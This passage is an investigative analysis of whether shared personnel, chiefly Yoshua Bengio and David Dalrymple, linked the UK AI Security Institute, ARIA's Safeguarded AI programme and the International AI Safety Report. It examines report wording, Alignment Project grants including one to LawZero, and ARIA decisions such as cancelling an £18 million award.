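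A bigger limitation is that the committees heard from the people at the top, and none of these sessions took evidence from Dalrymple, who chose what Safeguarded AI funded while advising AISI, or from Ammann or Irving. If the two bodies' researchers exchanged ideas, those three were far more likely to know about it than a chair who stayed out of programme decisions. Such contact may not have left a record. When an MP asked in 2023 whether the UK should have a permanent summit representative, Clifford said that was a matter for the department and Mian had his phone number if he needed advice.

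## Whether the International AI Safety Report favoured its chair's own research

Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report's interim report, two full reports and two shorter updates, published between May 2024 and February 2026. Anyone can check how these publications treated the research that ARIA had hired him to advise on.

In May 2024, Bengio, Dalrymple, Ammann and 14 co-authors published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the position paper that named and defined this approach. They argued that the approach could plausibly produce safety guarantees without making AI uncompetitive. They also called for a policy under which developers of sufficiently risky or capable systems would bear the burden of demonstrating such guarantees.

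When Bengio joined Safeguarded AI that August, he was already chairing a report to governments on how well different safety methods work, including the programme's own. A flattering passage about that method would have promoted his own ideas and raised the standing of ARIA's programme with the officials who funded it.

### Who controls the wording

Bengio had considerable formal power to favour his own research. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the interim and first full reports, gave the chair the final decision on their scope, choice of writers and content, including the wording. He also appointed the senior advisers.

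The expert panel, nominated by governments and international bodies, has much less power. Under the rules, its members meet at least twice per report, with Bengio as chair, and comment on drafts. If they cannot agree, he decides, and anyone who still objects can have a dissenting view printed in the report. Members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the government's panel list for the *International AI Safety Report*, so a slanted passage could spread to many countries.

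Only one panel member recorded a dissent in the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, found the tone too negative and wanted more on human rights and the effects on society. Nobody recorded a complaint that the report overstated the promise of mathematical guarantees. However, a member who thought a paragraph or two too favourable to them might not have filed a formal dissent.

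The second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had a writing team of more than 30. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts of each part. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft, and the writers and Bengio decided which comments to accept.

The 2026 edition describes the writers as jointly having "full discretion" over the content, which is slightly at odds with rules that gave Bengio, as chair, the last word. The phrase most likely means that governments could not dictate the text, while Bengio could still overrule his colleagues. In his forewords to the interim and first full reports, he wrote that it had been important to him that the UK government agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

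AISI and Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, share the secretariat. In January 2025, the UK government agreed with the participating countries to keep providing it until they settled on a long-term international home (UK government, 2025). Under the original rules, the secretariat's duties include advising on the choice of writers, collecting the panel's comments and coordinating the resulting edits. This is a clear case of coordination, and it gives AISI's staff some influence over the text but gives ARIA no comparable influence.

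### What the rules required on interests

The rulebook's only line on conflicts of interest requires reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". It does not set up a register or a procedure for recusal. The government meant to review the rules before any further reports. By July 2025, the update log on its page about the *International AI Safety Report* showed a new list of panel members but no revision of the rules.

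The reports list each contributor's employer or institution. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists Bengio under the Université de Montréal and Mila, and leaves out his post at ARIA. The 2026 edition adds LawZero but not ARIA. Dalrymple's entry in the January 2025 edition names ARIA. A reader could therefore learn that an ARIA official had advised the writers, but not that Bengio, the chair, was advising that official's programme.

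The omission of Bengio's ARIA role looks like a lapse, even though the role was public, because few readers of a report on AI risk will look up its chair's other roles. If he had left ARIA by February 2026, the omission in the second full report would be easier to defend.

The organisers were more careful about companies. Bengio kept industry out of the interim report, explicitly to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited companies to submit evidence for the next one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among those that reviewed that report. The reference lists use an asterisk to mark sources published by AI companies and preprints with at least half their authors at such companies, but they don't mark sources written by the report's own contributors.

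### Contributors from ARIA and AISI

ARIA supplied one or two names to most editions, while AISI mainly supplied the secretariat:

| Edition | ARIA | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Dalrymple as senior adviser; McLean, an ARIA board member, as the UK's panel nominee | Hosted the secretariat and gave comments |
| First full report, January 2025 | Dalrymple as senior adviser | Eight secretariat staff; comments and support from Irving |
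| Second update, November 2025 | None | Eight secretariat staff |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Wheeler as a writer | Nine secretariat staff |

Wheeler, whose work at ARIA is outside Safeguarded AI, was also one of the authors of the first update, in October 2025.

Dalrymple's role is more relevant. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were senior advisers to the first two reports and wrote the position paper with Bengio and others. By November 2025, Dalrymple was no longer listed as a senior adviser. The organisers may have wanted to reduce the conflict of interest, but nine of the 32 senior advisers in the January 2025 edition, including Dalrymple, do not appear in the 2026 edition, so ordinary turnover would explain his departure just as well.

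### The interim report's five citations

The interim report, which came out before Bengio had any post at ARIA, gave the approach its most generous treatment. Its chapters on technical risk factors and safety methods cited the position paper five times, more often than almost any other source. They referred to AI that is "safe by design" or "provably safe", and did not use the terms "formal verification" or "Safeguarded AI".

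Each citation came with a caveat:

- Some researchers believed they could build AI systems that people could prove safe, by checking outputs that humans can interpret instead of a neural network's inner workings. Nobody had yet done this for the most advanced models.
- Some people had called for measures that rule out all overtly harmful behaviour. Developers could not yet rule out even one specific kind.
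- Guarantees might hold in conditions that the AI had never met in training or testing, which ordinary trial and error cannot promise. But useful, provable guarantees were not possible with current general-purpose models.
- Proofs could in theory cover every possible attack on a model. This was not possible with current methods either.
- Neural networks might produce explanations that people could verify. How to do this efficiently was an open problem.

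The assessment was sober. The "some researchers" in the first passage included the chair and two of his senior advisers, but readers had to look up the reference to learn this.

The timing is also a little suspicious. The position paper came out in the same month as the interim report, so the report's writers probably knew about it in advance. A paper by strangers would have been less likely to get five citations within weeks. But the writers kept up with new research generally, and they also cited an April 2024 Google DeepMind paper on medical AI. The five citations are the best evidence that Bengio's research got special attention, but his job at ARIA can't have been the reason. His authorship of the position paper is a better explanation, perhaps helped by Dalrymple's presence among the advisers.

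The interim report may also have favoured the approach less obviously, through the standard it used to judge existing methods. The chapter on safety methods opens with the finding that existing methods cannot prove that systems are safe, and the report's conclusion states that no existing technique gives quantitative guarantees about advanced AI. Both statements were true, but a reader who learns that every available method falls short of a guarantee may well conclude that governments should fund research on guarantees. Someone who thinks of safety as layered defences, which the same chapter also recommends, might have used a different standard.

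### How later editions treated the approach

Writing of the first full report ended on 5 December 2024, about four months after Bengio's appointment at ARIA. Its contents page lists sections on training more trustworthy models, monitoring and privacy, but none on proofs or guarantees. The text may still discuss them under other headings, as the interim report did. The 2026 edition is a clearer test, because planning for it began in February 2025, when Bengio had held the ARIA post for six months.

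The first of the two updates in between, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), covered new AI capabilities and their risks, so there was little reason for it to discuss proofs. The second covered technical safeguards and risk management, so it was an obvious place to promote Safeguarded AI.

The second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) did not favour its chair's own research. A search of the main text finds no mention of formal verification, provable or guaranteed safety, Safeguarded AI or Scientist AI, Bengio's later proposal for safer AI. The phrase "safe-by-design" occurs once, applied to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings. That method offers no mathematical guarantee. The update was short and covered only the past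 year, so the writers may have found no progress on these topics worth reporting.

The writers treated some research from closer to AISI more favourably. The update refers three times to a paper on removing harmful material from AI training data. Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, and Stephen Casper, a member of the update's writing group, were among its authors. The writers reported evidence that this filtering protects openly downloadable models against misuse more robustly than some other methods. They may well have been right, but if self-citation is a problem for this report, it extends beyond the chair.

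In the second full report's section on technical safeguards, Bengio and colleagues gave mathematical proofs one short paragraph. They wrote that such proofs assume the AI will face the same conditions in use as in testing, that nobody has tested them against many types of attacker, and that they "cannot currently be scaled to large models". They also wrote that experts disagree considerably about how promising formal verification is, and noted a few pages later that it had seen little use in production systems. Neither passage names Guaranteed Safe AI, Safeguarded AI or Scientist AI.

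The 2026 edition gave less space to guarantees than the interim report did, although it was a longer report. Its conclusion starts on page 146, compared with page 83 in the interim report. The discussion was also less favourable. The interim report, published in 2024, listed as an advantage that guarantees might hold outside the conditions of training and testing, while the first objection in the 2026 edition was that the proofs depend on those conditions staying the same.

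The 2026 paragraph is arguably even unfair to ARIA's approach. It concerns proofs about the AI model itself, which are very hard to produce for a large model. ARIA's gatekeeper design avoids that problem by checking the AI's proposed actions instead. The interim report mentioned this distinction, and a chair keen to promote ARIA's programme would probably have kept it.

### How much the restrained verdicts prove

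These texts are fairly strong evidence against the simplest accusation, that Bengio used the report to advertise a programme he was advising. If he had, one would expect proofs to get more space and a more favourable verdict after August 2024, probably with a mention of ARIA. The 2026 edition instead gave them less space and a less favourable tone, and its passages on proofs do not mention ARIA.

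They are weaker evidence about Bengio's own conduct. The reviewers included AI companies and government nominees, who could have objected to an inflated claim, and he would have known that. The state of the research also made a positive verdict hard to defend. If someone had proved an important safety property of a leading AI model in 2025, a more positive passage would have been justified and would not have shown favouritism.

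*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), whose first-named author is Bengio, offers a limited comparison. It has a section on quantitative and formal verification, which cites Dalrymple. It states that these techniques might offer a strong foundation for safe systems, but that nobody could yet use them to give strong assurances about the most advanced AI. The update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), keeps a section on the subject and describes current methods as neither common nor practical for such systems.

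The Singapore document's verdicts are about as sober as the safety report's, though it gives the approach more space. That is natural in a list of research priorities, which can include a method because it is promising. But the document is not an independent check on the report, because its authors include Bengio, Russell, Casper and at least three other people who had worked on the interim report. This overlap, too, is probably due to the small pool of experts.

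Influence on framing is harder to rule out. The framing could, for example, favour Scientist AI, which Bengio and his co-authors proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a month after the first full report appeared. Scientist AI would not pursue goals of its own, and one of its uses would be to help researchers develop more powerful AI safely. The case for building it depends on AI agents, systems that plan and act by themselves, being dangerous. A report that dwells on the dangers of agents therefore strengthens that case, even if Scientist AI is never mentioned.

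The safety report gives agents a good deal of attention. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) named them as a key development for policymakers to watch. However, AI companies were investing heavily in agents at the time, so a chair with no research agenda would almost certainly have covered them too. The texts cannot show whether Bengio's interests increased that coverage.

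### Whether a chair should have a stake

There is a good case for a chair who is an active researcher. The field is unsettled, and the rules allow the report to cite work that has not been peer reviewed, so someone senior has to judge the quality of new papers. People who can do this have usually published on some safety method themselves. A chair who had not would depend more on the report's writers and might not notice when they oversold their own favourite methods.

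The case against is that the chair's stake matters more than anyone else's, because Bengio could overrule a writer who favoured their own work and nobody on the team could do the same to him. He also chose the writers, who might hesitate to criticise his research. The report is useful only if governments that distrust one another accept it as impartial, and an undisclosed interest could damage their trust in it even if every sentence is fair.

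The first argument seems strong enough to justify appointing someone like Bengio, but not to justify leaving ARIA off his list of affiliations, where it would have been easy to include. Nor does it explain why he should have had the final say on the few paragraphs about his own approach. One of the lead writers could have made that decision without the report losing any of Bengio's expertise.

### How Bengio separates his own views from the report's

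Bengio tries to keep his roles separate. The interim and first full reports carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the chair's views. By November 2025 the wording had changed to "does not necessarily represent". This is more believable, since a chair with the final say on a report's wording presumably agrees with most of it.

Bengio has also put some personal judgements in signed notes. OpenAI announced strong results for a model called o3 after the January 2025 edition had been written. Bengio added a chair's note about them, saying he was one of the experts who had until recently thought one of the model's breakthroughs was out of reach. In a separate paper, he urged policymakers to invest in safer approaches such as Scientist AI. The safety report itself makes no policy recommendations.

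In interviews, Bengio and the journalist have to make clear whether he is speaking as chair or as a researcher. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, published on the day of the 2026 launch, marks two of his answers as given as a researcher. In one, he argued that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest. The other answered whether researchers could solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, before AI transforms the world. He said he didn't know, and that he was putting all his energy into it.

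Other answers have no such label. Bengio told the same interviewer that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, so it was up to policymakers to respond. The first claim is close to the report's own findings, while the second is closer to a call for action. Readers would probably assume he was making both as chair. The United Nations now lists him as co-chair of its own scientific panel on AI, which gives him another role to keep separate.

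## What joint funding of alignment research shows

The clearest documented link between AISI and ARIA is the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research that AISI launched in July 2025. ARIA is a named backer of the fund and Bengio is an adviser. One of the fund's first grants went to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit.

### The fund and its backers

The fund started with over £15 million and nine backers besides AISI. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists them as ARIA, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in AWS computing credits. Private investors offered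 venture capital to companies.

By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £12 million increase, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other new backers were Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

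At least some backers of the joint fund seem to have paid for particular projects rather than pooling their money. CIFAR put in $1 million and supports four Canadian projects through its own research programme, according to Brooks's *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (2026). DSIT funded a German team, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). Under the rules in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), each grant agreement is between the host institution and the "funder(s)", and some backers may add their own scoring.

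The Alignment Project therefore looks more like a shared application process with several funders. The backers that paid still coordinated, because they used a process that AISI ran to help decide where their money went.

### What ARIA contributed

It is unclear whether ARIA contributed money to the fund. Neither AISI nor the government gave a figure for ARIA in the fund's announcements or on its website. ARIA may have provided money, reviewers or advice, or only allowed the fund to use its name.

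Other backers were more open. OpenAI gave its contribution as $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* and stated that the money would not influence the selection process. CIFAR published its total contribution and the projects it supports.

Any cash ARIA gave at the launch was probably small by ARIA's standards, since the first £15 million included the contributions of AISI and all nine original backers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the time that the total was far below Safeguarded AI's £59 million.

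ARIA has also promised to publish the recipients of its programme funding, and its lists of Safeguarded AI teams do not mention the Alignment Project. This is some evidence that the programme did not pay grantees directly, although ARIA could have transferred money to AISI or used another budget. ARIA's collaboration agreement with AISI, signed in the month the fund launched, may well set out what ARIA was to provide. If it does, publishing it would settle the question.

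Ammann, who worked on Safeguarded AI, spoke for ARIA at the launch. She highlighted the chance to collaborate on "mathematically rigorous understanding and assurances" for advanced AI, which she expected to complement ARIA's programme. So the Safeguarded AI team had at least some interest in the fund and a specific kind of joint work in mind, though she was describing opportunities rather than a project that had begun.

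ARIA is named as a backer without a funding figure or a specific task, so its role may be only an endorsement, which would show shared credibility rather than coordination. Even a modest payment would count as coordination, but it would not show that Clifford, Bengio or Dalrymple had arranged it. Ammann, the only person publicly tied to ARIA's decision to join, has no known post at AISI.

### How AISI chose the 60 projects

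More than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI's rules and its account of the results give the following steps:

1. AISI staff called Research Sponsors judged short proposals on their relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on the team's ability to do the work. AISI shortlisted 101, or about one in eight.
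2. Each shortlisted team spent a few weeks improving its plan and budget with a Research Sponsor.
3. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. Research Sponsors could not sit on this panel, because they might favour proposals they had helped to write.
4. A board made the final decisions. AISI called it the "Selection Board Panel" in the rules and, apparently, the "moderation board" when it announced the results.

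The board approved 60 projects in eight countries. These projects made up 59% of the shortlist and at most 7.5% of all applications. If the full £27 million went to them, the average award was about £450,000.

OpenAI described its grant as paying for additional projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the same average grant size, the original £15 million would have covered only about 33 projects, so the later backers may have greatly increased the number funded.

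AISI did not name the reviewers or board members in its rules or announcement. ARIA could have contributed staff time by supplying some of them, but there is no evidence that it did.

### The grant to Bengio's non-profit

AISI listed LawZero's project first among three examples when it announced the awards. According to LawZero, Bengio is its founder, co-president and scientific director. He had been on the Alignment Project's advisory board since the project launched.

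The grant supports work on Scientist AI, Bengio's proposed AI with no goals of its own. One part of the project tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. For example, if a forum user writes that a bank is about to collapse, an ordinary language model may learn to repeat the claim in the same confident tone. LawZero wants its model to treat the post as an anonymous user's claim, which may or may not be true.

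The other part splits the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the argument. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency (tendency to pursue its own aims) as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people.

This division of labour resembles ARIA's gatekeeper design, but ARIA's checker relies on mathematical proofs, while LawZero's is a trained model that a persuasive but wrong argument might fool. LawZero has since moved somewhat closer to ARIA's approach with *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced a mathematical framework and a formal safety case (a structured argument that the system would be safe) for Scientist AI. AISI's description of the funded project does not mention any of ARIA's tools or theory.

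AISI has not published the amount LawZero received. Grants normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, though the backers could give more. Even £1 million would have been about 4% of the $35 million that LawZero had raised by the time of a grant from the Gates Foundation. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). AISI's approval may have helped LawZero more than the money did, but there is no sign that the approval influenced Canada and Germany.

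Bengio's influence on the awards depends on what the advisory board did, and official descriptions of its role vary. The UK AI Security Institute says on the fund's website that the advisers "will guide the direction and research focus". The government described the project as "guided by" the board at the launch and "led by" it in February 2026. It listed the same seven names both times, so the change is probably loose drafting.

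AISI's 23-page rules for applicants cover details such as university overheads but give the advisers no role in assessing proposals. Bengio and the other six advisers probably helped to set research priorities and did not vote on awards. An adviser could still favour his own organisation by steering the priorities towards its work. But the priorities were broad enough to include Scientist AI whoever wrote them, since one of the two main questions was how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions in the first place.

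There is no public record that Bengio recused himself, but this means little if he had no vote. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and a funder careful enough to keep Research Sponsors off the panel would probably have noticed an application from an adviser's own non-profit. LawZero would have been a strong applicant anyway, because it was well-funded and worked on the problem the fund was for.

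The disclosure was poor, though. AISI's announcement identified Bengio as LawZero's founder but did not mention that he advised the fund. The government's press release listed him as an adviser, along with his posts at the Université de Montréal and Mila, but left out LawZero and ARIA. A reader needed both documents to see that an adviser's organisation had won a grant. If Bengio took no part in the decision, AISI could have said so in one sentence.

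### Whether both bodies funded the same researchers

If AISI and Safeguarded AI were building a joint research programme, some teams would probably have money from both, or AISI's grantees would be using ARIA's tools. AISI, CIFAR, the ELLIS Institute and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describe ten of the 60 awards between them:

| Project lead | Subject | Resemblance to Safeguarded AI |
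|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Scientist AI | A separate checker, but not one based on proofs |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, Yale and MIT | Economic rules and incentives for controlling AI | None obvious |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | More predictable ways to train AI | Some, in the use of known probability distributions |
| Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Game theory for groups of AI agents | Seeks provable guarantees |
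| Linglong Kong, Alberta | Whether corrective training after deployment is reliable | None obvious |
| Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Simulated physics data for studying how AI learns | None obvious |
| Bei Jiang, Alberta | Estimating the risk of very rare failures | Puts numbers on small risks |
| Ben Van Roy, Stanford | A mathematical model of how training produces dangerous AI | Mathematical, but about training |
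| John Duchi, Stanford | The data AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences | None obvious |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, Tübingen | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | None obvious |

None of these project leads is among the leaders of the 22 theory teams that ARIA lists. Those teams were developing mathematical languages for writing world models, safety specifications and proofs. ARIA has since marked seven of the projects as closed and the other 15 as active.

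The count of zero shared grantees is only limited evidence against coordination between AISI and ARIA. At least 15 of ARIA's 22 teams list a British institution, while all ten of the Alignment Project awards went to researchers in North America or Germany, so one would expect little overlap even if AISI and ARIA had planned their grants together. Any shared grantees are more likely to be among AISI's British awards. The count also leaves out ARIA's other strands, such as the six teams it funded to study how the technology would fit with law, ethics and public values.

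Jin's project has the aim closest to Safeguarded AI's, because it seeks to prove that groups of AI agents will behave acceptably. Jiang's project deals with failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Checking whether the chance of a power-grid failure is below one in a million poses much the same problem. But Jin plans to use game theory and Jiang plans to use standard statistical tools, and the published descriptions do not mention ARIA's languages, software or proof methods.

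Researchers can also become interested in guarantees without any contact with ARIA. Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, two theoretical computer scientists on the Alignment Project's advisory board, both praised the fund for seeking "provable guarantees of alignment". Proofs are central to their field, so their enthusiasm fits the small-pool explanation at least as well as it fits any influence from Safeguarded AI.

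### Other joint work, and why ARIA may have joined

Beyond the fund, there is little sign of joint technical work. ARIA's funding page for Safeguarded AI lists one open call for proposals and six archived ones, covering theory, software, social questions, machine learning and applications. None is joint with AISI. The open call is for cybersecurity software with machine-checked proofs, which would be an obvious subject for the two bodies to share, since AISI also works on AI and cyber risks.

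No secondment between AISI and ARIA has turned up, nor has a technical paper co-written by their staff. A joint paper would be fairly easy to spot because authors usually list their affiliations, but informal help would be harder to see, and Dalrymple could have given AISI plenty of it as an unpaid adviser. Still, Ammann spoke in July 2025 of opportunities to partner, and 16 months later no public project matches her description.

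ARIA's decision to back the fund can be explained without overlapping roles. UKRI, the main public funder of research in the UK, joined at the same time. Charlotte Deane, who headed its engineering and physical sciences council, described the aim as coordinating with AISI to make national AI research more coherent. DSIT sponsored both UKRI and ARIA, so its officials could have asked both to take part. Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Australian institute also joined, and there is no reason to think they needed Clifford or Bengio to persuade them.

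The arrangement may not last. When AISI announced the first awards, it planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. On the website for *The Alignment Project*, it now describes a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Irving, who spoke for the institute at the launch, left in 2026, and the government broke up DSIT that July. Either change could have set the fund back. But Irving had no known post at ARIA, so even if the fund had depended on him, it would not have depended on an overlapping role.

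## Whether shared personnel changed decisions in Safeguarded AI

Joint grants and papers would reveal only some kinds of influence. An adviser with a post elsewhere could also have changed Safeguarded AI's own decisions by talking its director into or out of something. ARIA has made several large decisions about the programme since 2024, including scrapping an £18 million award, and has published enough about most of them to show who was involved.

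The table lists the programme's main decisions, including those in its "thesis", ARIA's word for a published plan. There is no sign that Bengio, the best-known adviser, had a formal vote on any of them. Dalrymple, who ran the programme until spring 2026, did have a formal say, and he was also an unpaid adviser to AISI for most or all of that time.

| Decision | When | Who decided, on the record | Known post at AISI? |
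|---|---|---|---|
| Broadening the machine-learning strand (the original TA2) | Apparently August 2024 | Dalrymple, who signed the thesis | Yes |
| Funding a handful of teams to prepare bids for that strand | About May 2025 | Dalrymple, with advice from reviewers | Yes |
| Cancelling the strand's £18 million award | Autumn 2025 | Dalrymple, with the chief executive's approval | Yes, Dalrymple |
| Dropping the second phase of the applications strand (the original TA3) | Early 2026 | Not stated, but Dalrymple was probably still director | Probably |
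| Awarding £22 million for cybersecurity | By mid-October 2026 | Not stated, but Ammann was director | No |

### What ARIA hired Bengio to do

Bengio's job was to give scientific and strategic advice across the programme, "with a particular focus on TA3 and TA2", according to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024). At the time, TA3 was the applications strand, whose teams would find uses for the gatekeeper, such as balancing a power grid. TA2 was the machine-learning strand, whose team would train AI to help write the world models, propose actions and check that those actions were safe.

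Later that year, ARIA described Bengio as "supporting the work led by" Dalrymple. In the April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA left the choice of projects to Dalrymple as Programme Director, advised by independent expert reviewers from inside and outside the agency. ARIA did not name the reviewers. Bengio may have been one, but he would then have given one opinion among several.

ARIA used Bengio's name mostly to recruit for the machine-learning strand. It wanted to give £18 million to a single UK non-profit with excellent security and a board devoted to the public interest. These were demanding requirements, and Dalrymple had listed in his thesis, as an open question, whether the programme would attract strong enough people. When it invited expressions of interest in August 2024, ARIA (2024) promised that the programme team would support the new organisation, and singled out Dalrymple and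 Bengio. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, an undated version that gives the size of the award, contains the same promise.

A Turing Award winner's offer to help probably gave the programme useful credibility. A researcher deciding whether to move to Britain and start a non-profit would be more likely to apply with that help on offer.

Bengio's title also came with some work. The April 2025 call offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Each team could meet Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice, for about 90 minutes each time. If five teams had each met them twice, Bengio would have spent about 15 hours in these meetings. Teams that applied too late for a grant could still win a meeting with the programme team, including Bengio.

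No notes from these meetings have turned up, nor any written advice or review by Bengio. The calls describe what ARIA planned for him, which may differ from what he did. Even 15 hours of excellent advice to ARIA would count as coordination only if Bengio brought in something from AISI or the International AI Safety Report, or took something back to them.

### The revision that looks most like Bengio's influence

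The decision that Bengio most likely influenced was a revision of the thesis, which appears to date from the month of his appointment.

In the earlier version, ARIA planned to train AI to search for "proof certificates". For a power grid, a certificate might show that the chance of a blackout stays below one in a million. A simple program could check every step of the proof. But such a proof may be too hard to find for a system as complicated as a national grid.

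In the revision, ARIA kept this option but added an easier one. A neural network could learn to estimate the chance of a blackout directly, using amortised inference, which does the hard calculation during training so that the network can produce new estimates quickly. Some of these methods guarantee the right answer only with unlimited computing. On a real computer, the network might put the risk at one in a million when it was one in ten thousand, and there would be no proof to check the estimate against. ARIA accepted such estimates provided the method included adversarial training, which deliberately looks for bad cases.

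This loosened the standard considerably, in a way that suits Bengio's work on training neural networks to approximate probabilities that are too hard to calculate exactly. ARIA also graded the acceptable methods on a scale from the position paper that he, Dalrymple and others had published that May.

The timing makes it less likely that Bengio's new post led to the revisions. He and Dalrymple were already writing together before the appointment, and the earlier thesis had warned that the structure of the machine-learning strand might change. ARIA credited the revisions to public feedback and discussions with experts, whom it did not name. Bengio was fairly likely one of them. If so, Dalrymple could have received the same advice from him as a co-author, without the appointment. The revisions also did not require any contact with AISI or the safety report.

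### How ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

ARIA opened the competition for the £18 million on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. It asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages and evidence of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Evaluators from inside and outside the agency would help with the selection, and shortlisted teams would meet the Programme Directors. This time, ARIA's description of the process did not mention a Scientific Director.

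ARIA never made the award. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Close to the deadline, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose no winner. The chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, and he quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who approved the decision.

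Dalrymple's reason was that AI companies would soon build much of what he had planned to fund. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He also cited higher-than-expected results from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. ARIA moved the £18 million into its tools for mathematical modelling and proof, which it planned to release openly so the companies' models could use them.

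The interview does not mention Bengio or AISI. Bengio's absence is striking because ARIA was scrapping one of the two strands he was supposed to focus on, and Dalrymple was unusually specific about who had taken part. Bengio may have given his view on another day, and a short interview leaves things out. But ARIA seems to have made the decision in one conversation and one call, which gave an outside adviser little opportunity to influence it.

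Dalrymple's own role is harder to judge. As an AISI adviser, he might have heard about unpublished test results. These could have convinced him that AI was advancing faster than he had planned for, and he would have been unlikely to discuss them in an interview on ARIA's website. There is no record that this happened.

ARIA would very probably have cancelled the award even if Dalrymple had never advised AISI. METR's public measurements supported the same decision, and ARIA had been hedging since April, when it warned that it might fund nobody and asked applicants to predict how much general progress in AI would improve their results anyway.

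### Whether Bengio stayed on

The applications strand lasted a few months longer. ARIA had set aside £5.4 million for its first phase, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that there were nine teams. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA planned to narrow the possible uses to between two and four in July 2026 and have products or real trials running by the end of 2027.

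In early 2026 ARIA dropped this second phase and redirected the strand towards cybersecurity. It explained that the original plan had relied on a guess that if companies kept their most dangerous AI off general sale, customers would have a good reason to use it through a gatekeeper. It now considered that guess wrong. ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them. ARIA did not name the people who made or advised on the decision to drop the phase.

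Within about 18 months of Bengio's appointment, ARIA had cancelled one of his two main strands and redirected the other. It is unclear whether he kept the post. The call of 2 April 2025 is the latest dated ARIA document found that names him as Scientific Director. The team lists from October and November 2026 do not include him, and the thesis from May 2026 does not mention him as a member of the programme.

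The team lists are weak evidence, however, because ARIA also left him off its list in early April 2025, at about the time it was promising applicants meetings with him. No announcement of his departure has turned up. Most likely, the job lapsed once there was little left for him to advise on, but he could still hold the title. The 2026 lists include no other Scientific Director, so ARIA does not seem to have looked for a successor.

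### AISI's place in the programme's plans

If AISI had influenced Safeguarded AI, the theses would be a natural place for ARIA to mention it. AISI's share of them grew in 2024 and had disappeared by 2026:

| ARIA document | What it contains about AISI |
|---|---|
| Thesis, early 2024 | One sentence promising to look for areas of collaboration before launch |
| Revised thesis, apparently August 2024 | The same sentence, and a paragraph on how the two bodies' work differs |
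| Calls for proposals, April and June 2025 | A question to applicants about their future relationship with AISI |
| Interview with Dalrymple, November 2025 | Nothing |
| New thesis, May 2026 | Nothing |

The paragraph in the revised thesis comes closest to a plan for joint work between ARIA and AISI. ARIA called their efforts "deeply complementary". AISI did technical work that directly informed policy, while ARIA funded basic research that might produce results in three to ten years. ARIA also planned to help AISI analyse safety cases for Safeguarded AI and similar methods.

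Under that plan, ARIA would help AISI. Neither version of the 2024 thesis included a plan to use AISI's test results or to build something AISI had asked for. Dalrymple justified the programme partly by the weakness of the kind of testing AISI does. He argued that evaluators can ask a model only a limited number of questions, so a clean result gives "very little confidence" that users won't find a problem with some other question. He had similar doubts about red-teaming, in which skilled people try to make a model misbehave. Dalrymple was an AISI adviser when he wrote this, so the overlap had evidently not made him an advocate for AISI's methods.

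The 2025 calls gave AISI a small place in the selection by requiring applicants to explain how their organisation would remain an asset to the UK, including how it would work with bodies such as AISI. A good answer could in principle have helped an applicant win the £18 million, but ARIA cancelled the award, so the question had no effect on who got the money.

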